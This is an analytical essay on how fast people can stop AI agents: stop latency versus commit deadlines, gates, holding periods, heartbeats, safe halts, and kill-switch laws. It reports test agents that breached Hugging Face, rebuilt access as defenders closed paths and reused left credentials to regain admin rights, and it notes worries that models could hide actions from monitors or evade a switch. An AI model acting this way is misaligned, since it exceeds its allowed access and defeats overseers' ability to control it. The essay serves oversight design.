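Suppose two overseers both take 7.8 seconds on average to stop an agent. One always takes 7.8 seconds. The other takes 2 seconds in nine incidents out of ten, but 60 seconds in the tenth because she is away from her desk.

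| Time until the action commits | The steady overseer succeeds | The uneven overseer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Never | 90% of the time |
| 10 seconds | Always | 90% of the time |
| 70 seconds | Always | Always |

With a deadline of 10 seconds, one of the overseers fails in one incident out of ten, even though both have average response times below the deadline. Training her to react in 1 second instead of 2 would lower her average to 6.9 seconds but prevent none of these failures. Halving the number of times she is away would halve the failures.

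For a long stream of small actions, the average delay is a better guide. If an agent deletes one email a second from a very full inbox, both overseers lose an average of 7.8 emails per incident, though the uneven overseer loses either 2 or 60 each time. If the inbox holds only 20 emails, her average loss drops to 3.8, because even with her longest delay she can't lose more than 20.

Real delays often have a long tail. With GPT-4o-mini, the robot controller in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* had a median delay of 4.4 seconds, but one command in twenty took 13 seconds or more. Delays can also grow during a session. In a run with a Claude model that reprocessed the whole conversation at every turn, the median rose from 17.6 seconds in early turns to 85 seconds in late ones. An estimate based only on the early turns would have been about a fifth of the later delay.

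Zhang and colleagues warn that the risk of a collision depends on outliers rather than the average take-over time. A driver who has fallen asleep adds far more risk than one who is half a second slow. The published averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, so they understate how long people take to react.

### Detecting trouble without a clear signal

How far the comparison with a stop-signal experiment holds can only be inferred, because the studies of agents and drivers were designed to answer other questions. The most obvious difference is that the signal is unmistakable in the laboratory.

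For an AI agent, even trained observers may disagree about whether there was a signal. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three people the same record of 56 actions by an agent fixing a software bug, and the same written rules for marking where someone should have stepped in. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A small AI model never called for an intervention, and larger ones matched one annotator's choices only weakly.

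In this single run, the agent struggled but eventually fixed the bug, so the observers had no disaster to spot. They would probably agree more about a command to erase a database. Intrusions can also be hard to see. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the attack by using language models to sort its security data and linking several signals that stood out from the daily noise.

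Reviewers can disagree about when the first sign appeared without changing whether a given stop was in time. If one reviewer places the sign ten seconds earlier than another, both *C* and *L* become ten seconds longer. The choice of first sign matters when someone takes *L* from one study and *C* from another, because the two may be timed from different points. A driver's take-over time usually starts with an alarm, whereas an overseer's stop latency also includes any time before the alarm. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the stop latency came before the alarm.

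Unlike volunteers, overseers may be able to predict when they will need to stop an action. Matzke and colleagues explain that the standard analysis assumes no particular arrow predicts a stop signal. If left arrows always came with one, people would learn to hold back whenever they saw a left arrow. An overseer can learn to suspect commands containing "delete" and put her finger on the key before reading the rest. She would be faster than an experiment with random signals suggests, but she would probably also stop more harmless deletions.

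### When one time depends on the other

The simplest way to calculate P(*L* < *C*) is to measure the two times separately and assume they are unrelated. The result can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose half of all incidents leave the operator 10 seconds to stop the agent and half leave 100, and she takes 5 seconds half the time and 50 seconds the other half. If her speed is unrelated to the incident, she stops all the 100-second incidents and half of the 10-second ones, or 75% overall. She stops every incident if she always takes 5 seconds on the 10-second ones, but only 50% if she always takes 50 seconds on them.

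Drivers tend to respond faster when they have less time. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared, giving drivers more time to respond made them about 1.35 seconds slower. One group with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seats. Times from relaxed drills may therefore overestimate how long an operator would take in an emergency.

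A fast agent may have the opposite effect. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's observation that agents based on language models increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". If a faster attack produces more to read, *L* grows as *C* shrinks. Trying to stop an agent can also change what it does. In the laboratory, a stop signal may slow a keypress, but it does not prompt a search for another way to press the key. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

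Estimates of how late a person can stop change little when the independence assumption fails, but this may not be true for agents. An overseer can avoid the assumption by staging whole incidents and counting how many she stops in time, instead of measuring *L* and *C* separately.

### Many agents at once

A laboratory volunteer has one or two movements to cancel, whereas about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The number of agents affects both formulas. If ten agents each delete one email a second, they delete 600 emails during a stop that takes a minute, while a single agent would delete 60.

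If each agent needs a separate stop, the chance of stopping them all in time falls quickly as the number of agents grows. Suppose each stop has a 99% chance of being in time and the stops succeed or fail independently. With 100 agents, the chance that all the stops are in time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 700 agents, it is less than one in a thousand. A single switch that halts them all at once would keep the chance at 99%. In people, the body-wide suppression that follows a stop signal works rather like such a switch.

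Stopping every agent may still not end their joint work. On 19 July, agents built on a different model were taking a separate test at OpenAI when they found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the shared software repository. OpenAI reports that they used these to regain administrator access. The race model ends when either the action or the stop finishes first, so it doesn't cover other agents resuming the work later.

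### A deadline that designers can know and move

A software designer can record an action's commit point, though a person's point of no return may be impossible to determine on any one trial. Khan had each test tool write a log entry at the step where its effect happened, so the log shows whether the effect came before or after a stop.

Designers can also postpone the commit point, and the formula shows how much a delay helps. The uneven overseer, who takes either 2 or 60 seconds, can never prevent an action that commits after 1 second. If the designer adds a two-second wait, the overseer prevents it 90% of the time. Lengthening the wait to 50 seconds doesn't help further, because her 60-second responses still come too late. Only a wait of more than 59 seconds would let her prevent the action in the remaining 10% of cases.

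People in stop-signal experiments gain little by pressing later, because the experiment then delays the signal too. An agent's designer doesn't face this adjustment and can hold an action until someone decides whether to allow it. Khan built a gate that does this. It adds only about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if every action must pass through it. With such a gate, *C* lasts as long as the overseer needs, though she can still approve a dangerous command by mistake, as most of the developers in Anthropic's experiment did.

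## Where should the last chance to stop be placed?

An overseer who keeps intervening too late can try to get faster, or someone can rearrange the action to give her more time. Delaying the commit point by a second helps as much as cutting the stop latency by a second. The methods differ in their drawbacks and in what happens when nobody is watching.

| Method | What it changes | Delay | Load on people | False stops |
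|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate run by a person | The action waits for her answer | As long as she takes | High, and she gets used to approving | Few, but work stalls while she is away |
| Gate run by a program | The action waits for the check | Microseconds to seconds | Only the cases it passes on | Every harmless action it blocks |
| Holding period | The action commits later | The whole period | Low, but someone has to look | None by itself |
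| Small steps with checkpoints | Each commit does less and is easier to reverse | The time to save each checkpoint | Low | Cheaper, because little work is lost |
| Heartbeat | The agent halts if a signal stops coming | Almost none | Low if a program sends it | One whenever the signal gets lost |
| Faster monitoring | Detection takes less time | Little | Grows with the number of alarms | Grow as the monitor becomes more sensitive |

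### Gates

The fastest gates apply written rules. Tallam measured a program that decides in under ten microseconds whether to allow an action, but the measurement covers only the core of the design, without a live agent. The program can check only what somebody has written down. A language model can judge commands that no rule covers, but it takes longer. The slower check in the *SAFETY SENTRY* test took 1.57 seconds, which would make each of that agent's steps about 40% longer.

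Besides allowing or blocking an action, Tallam's gate can pause it, refer it to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the request, delay it until a condition is met, or roll back an effect. It also tracks the session, so what an agent has already read can limit what it may send. If any part of the system fails to confirm an action, the action does not go ahead. This is the right default for a payment or a deletion, but a fault in the gate can then halt every agent behind it.

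A person checking commands takes more time than software and may catch fewer dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, developers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the company's automatic check would have blocked 89%. If both checked every command and their mistakes were unrelated, 9.5% of dangerous commands would get past both (11% × 86.4%), compared with 11% for the software alone. Adding the person would reduce the share missed by 1.5 percentage points, but would require them to answer every prompt.

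The overseer could be more useful if she saw fewer prompts. Anthropic judged 0.8% of its customers' agent actions irreversible, so if only those needed her approval, she would see 8 prompts for every 1,000 actions. People probably read eight prompts more carefully than a thousand, though the experiment did not test this.

### Holding periods

An action held at a gate never happens if nobody answers, whereas an action in a holding period goes ahead unless somebody objects. A holding period therefore suits an agent that is usually right, provided that a person or a monitor checks the queue before the time runs out.

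If an agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a row and each is held for one minute, it spends nearly 17 hours waiting. If only eight of those calls are irreversible, holding just those eight reduces the wait to eight minutes, or less if the agent can work on something else in the meantime. The hard part is identifying which calls are irreversible.

The service that receives a request can also hold it. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds because its cloud provider carried out the deletion immediately. If the provider had hidden the volume for a day before erasing it, PocketOS could have asked for it back. This kind of hold takes up storage but doesn't delay the agent, which can carry on as if the volume were gone. It is less suitable when the owner needs the data erased at once, for example after a privacy request.

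A held action can also go out of date. Someone may pay an invoice by hand while the agent's payment for the same invoice is still waiting. The tool should therefore check the facts again when the hold ends.

### Small steps and checkpoints

If an agent deletes 300 emails in batches of ten rather than all at once, the owner has up to thirty chances to stop it instead of one. Smaller batches take more requests and usually more time.

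Checkpoints have a similar cost. Suppose saving a checkpoint takes *c* seconds, the agent saves one every *t* seconds, and someone stops it once every *M* seconds on average. Saving takes up a share *c*/*t* of the working time. A stop typically comes halfway between two checkpoints and wastes *t*/2 seconds of work, a share of *t*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when

*t* = √(2*cM*)

If a checkpoint takes 5 seconds and the agent is stopped every four hours, it should save about every six minutes. Saving and lost work then take up about 2.6% of its time.

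Frequent checkpoints also let the overseer stop the agent on weaker evidence, because an unnecessary halt might waste only three minutes of work. However, the formula includes only the agent's own lost time. The interval should be shorter if other people start to use the agent's output between checkpoints. Returning to a checkpoint also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

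### Heartbeats and faster monitoring

A heartbeat is a regular signal that gives an agent permission to continue. The overseer stops the agent by withholding the signal, so the stop works even if the connection is down or the agent ignores messages. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall (2026) reports a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, to build heartbeats into data-centre chips. Each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working without one.

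With a one-minute interval, the chip runs for up to 60 seconds after the overseer decides to stop it, and for 30 seconds on average. That is too slow to prevent a single deletion but fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days. A shorter interval would stop the chip sooner but give the signal more chances to get lost.

If one message in 100,000 gets lost, a thousand chips that each need a message every minute would have about 14 accidental halts a day. Stopping a chip only after three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate these halts, but a real stop would take two minutes longer. A network failure lasting several minutes would still halt all the chips at once.

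Faster monitoring helps most when detection is the slow step, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a monitor catches nine of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Only 9 of its 109 alarms are real. If each alarm halts an agent for five minutes, the agents lose about nine hours of work a day in total. A less disruptive response to an uncertain alarm is to hold the agent's next irreversible action until someone has checked the alarm.

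### When halting does the harm

A half-finished job can cause harm even after the agent has been stopped. Suppose an agent is moving a million customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies a thousand records at a time and then deletes the originals. If the overseer stops it between the two steps, a thousand customers are in both databases, and the next billing run may charge them twice. If the company's website already reads only the new database, customers whose records have not moved can't log in.

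A stop can also take away something that other people need. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after the US government's order. One of them, Mythos 5, had gone only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who lost access to it. According to Perez, Anthropic objected that the weakness behind the order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic trained a filter to block the weakness, then restored access in stages until 1 July.

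A halt should therefore leave the system in a safe state, but Perez found no law or standard that defines one for AI. A workable test is whether things would get worse if nobody touched the system overnight. The migration passes this test when every record is in exactly one database, the website's directory lists the right location for each record, nothing is running or scheduled, and a log shows how far the agent got. The agent can reach this point by finishing its current batch of a thousand records and updating the directory.

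An agent that runs a continuous service may not be able to stop safely. If it controls the cooling in a data center, for example, it can stop safely only once a backup system or a person has taken over. Someone has to prepare that backup before the emergency.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers have long had to choose between a quick stop and an orderly one. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The analogy in the right-hand column is not part of the standard.

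| Category | What happens to the machine | A comparable stop for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Kill its processes and revoke its credentials |
| 1 | It brakes under power, then loses power | Let it finish or undo the current step, then kill it |
| 2 | It brakes under power, and the power stays on | Pause it, ready to continue |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Similarly, a paused agent with working credentials could start acting again. The choice between 0 and 1 depends on the hazard. A heavy saw blade may coast for many seconds after losing power, so braking it with the motor before cutting the power is safer and quicker.

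A category 1 stop suits the migrating agent if it is merely slow or has the wrong settings. If the agent is sending customer records to a stranger, it leaks more data every second, and an untidy halt does less harm than a delay. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly advise choosing the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. To do that, responders need to know where the incident is coming from, who controls the switch and how to check that it worked.

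Kubernetes' usual grace period is a category 1 stop with a time limit, so it suits the slow migration better than the leak.

### How far away to put the sensor

A light curtain is a row of beams in front of a dangerous machine, which stops when a hand breaks one of them. If the curtain is too close, the hand arrives before the machine has stopped. The 2010 edition of another standard, ISO 13855, gives the minimum distance as

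*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*K* is the speed of the approaching hand, and *T* is the time from the moment it breaks a beam until the machine is still. *C* is an extra distance for how far fingers can reach between the beams before the curtain detects them. (It has nothing to do with the *C* of the race formula.)

Take a press that needs 0.12 seconds to stop and a curtain that needs 0.03 seconds to respond, so *T* is 0.15 seconds. The standard sets *K* at 2,000 mm a second for short distances. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm. The curtain must be at least

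2,000 × 0.15 + 128 = 428 mm

from the danger point. If the brakes wear and the press takes 0.03 seconds longer to stop, the distance grows to 488 mm. Engineers have to measure the stopping time again and move the curtain.

The rule places the sensor far enough ahead to allow for the existing stopping time. For an agent's irreversible action, the equivalent is a holding period at least as long as the stop latency plus the time the action can wait in the queue before the monitor sees it. Suppose a monitor checks the queue every 5 seconds, and in drills the operator stops the agent within 60 seconds 95% of the time. A 65-second hold would then be long enough in about 95% of cases. If someone doubles the container's grace period, the hold has to grow too.

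A press is easier to guard than an agent because a hand can reach the press only through the light curtain, while an agent may find another tool or account that has no hold.

### The speed after which a crew continues

During take-off, an aircraft reaches a speed above which stopping is more dangerous than carrying on. The crew works out this decision speed, called V1, before each take-off from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, the crew brakes. Above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop, so they take off on the remaining power and come back to land.

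V1 is the latest speed at which the crew can begin to stop, so they have to notice the failure and decide before they reach it. American certification rules add a margin to the stopping distance, equal to the ground the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1. At 140 knots, that is about 144 metres.

Many airlines also require a stronger reason to stop as the aircraft speeds up and stopping becomes more dangerous. Below 80 or 100 knots, a crew may stop for a minor warning. Between that speed and V1, they stop only for something serious, such as an engine failure or a fire.

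A migration can have a similar decision point. Suppose it takes an hour, customers can't log in until all the records are back in one place, and undoing the work takes as long as doing it did. After 20 minutes, going back takes 20 minutes and finishing takes 40, so a stop should lead to a reversal. Past 30 minutes, finishing is quicker. The team can write down this turning point before the agent starts.

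Continuing after V1 is safe only because designers have to prove that the aircraft can climb with one engine out. A team that wants its agent to finish a faulty migration also needs a tested way to finish it, perhaps with a plain script in place of the agent. If the migration is corrupting records, the team should stop it at any point, just as a crew may have to brake after V1 if the aircraft can't fly.

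### What laws and guidance ask about time

The best-known legal requirement for a stop is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, but it sets no time limit.

It also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses, including some in employment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline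 updated in October 2026.

Many agents will fall outside the rule even then. An assistant that sorts someone's email is not normally a high-risk system. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment also moved AI in machinery largely under the separate Machinery Regulation.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to a system while it is running: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information services, and Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but no particular body is responsible for carrying it out. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident with technical measures, which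 can include suspending the system. State agencies can also order a suspension.

The deadlines that Perez describes mostly concern paperwork and corrections.

| Rule | Time allowed | What has to happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 in some cases | The provider reports the incident |
| EU AI Act, systems that break the rules | At most 15 working days | The operator corrects, withdraws or recalls the system |
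| California's AI Transparency Act | 96 hours | A provider revokes the licence of a customer who has disabled the required labelling |

None of them limits how long a running system may take to halt. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closest. In it, Microsoft tells developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, including how long each takes to reach every place where the system runs. That time is part of the stop latency, but Microsoft sets no maximum for it.

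Under broader guidance that researchers, companies and government institutes agreed on in Singapore in 2026, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent "at any point", with responses ranging from slowing it down to shutting it off. Whoever controls the agent's environment should also undo its effects where necessary. This guidance gives no times either. An agent that sends irreversible requests can't be reversed "at any point" unless a gate or a hold comes before each request.

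### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

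The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

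The bill sets several deadlines, but none for the halt itself. A company must report an incident within 15 days. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force meanwhile. It must preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has carried out the order "as soon as practicable". The government would then verify the shutdown. By contrast, Perez finds that the EU's AI Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

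An order can come only after the Secretary has determined that an incident "has occurred". Some of the listed incidents can occur before anyone is hurt, such as a system hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The list also includes incidents that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and in those cases the order can only prevent further harm.

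### Should the law require a switch?

The argument for a mandate starts with companies' incentives. Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" but thinks companies have little reason to use one, since a shutdown loses them business. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that large AI companies have agreed to show the US government new systems before release, but the agreement is voluntary and doesn't require a switch.

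Opponents can reply that the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill also applies only to technology that a company offers to others, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack involved an unreleased model. Congress could close both gaps by changing the definitions.

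Speed is a harder problem. Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to establish what had happened and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. In July, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face announced it, so the government would not have known whom to order before then. A power like this could end a long campaign by an identified system, but it is far too slow to stop a single payment or deletion.

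Critics also worry about unnecessary shutdowns. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the risk to businesses that depend on a model, and Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the facts. The bill would partly address this by requiring regulators to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure and graduated measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to a backup. But it does not require a backup to exist, and the company's appeal would not shorten an outage by much because the Secretary has five days to answer.

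Two other objections apply to any mandate. DW reports concern that future models may learn to get around a switch, and notes that the government would still depend on companies to carry out its orders. Neither objection shows that having no switch would be better, but both are reasons to test switches regularly and keep them out of the agent's reach.

The duty to build and maintain a switch is easier to defend than the power to order its use, because the company's own staff can act on an alarm long before a government department can. The duty would be stronger if it included a time limit, but the limit would need to vary by system, since an hour may be soon enough to stop one agent and a second too late for another. Lawmakers could borrow the approach of machine safety and require each operator to measure how long its stop takes and to delay irreversible actions for at least that long.
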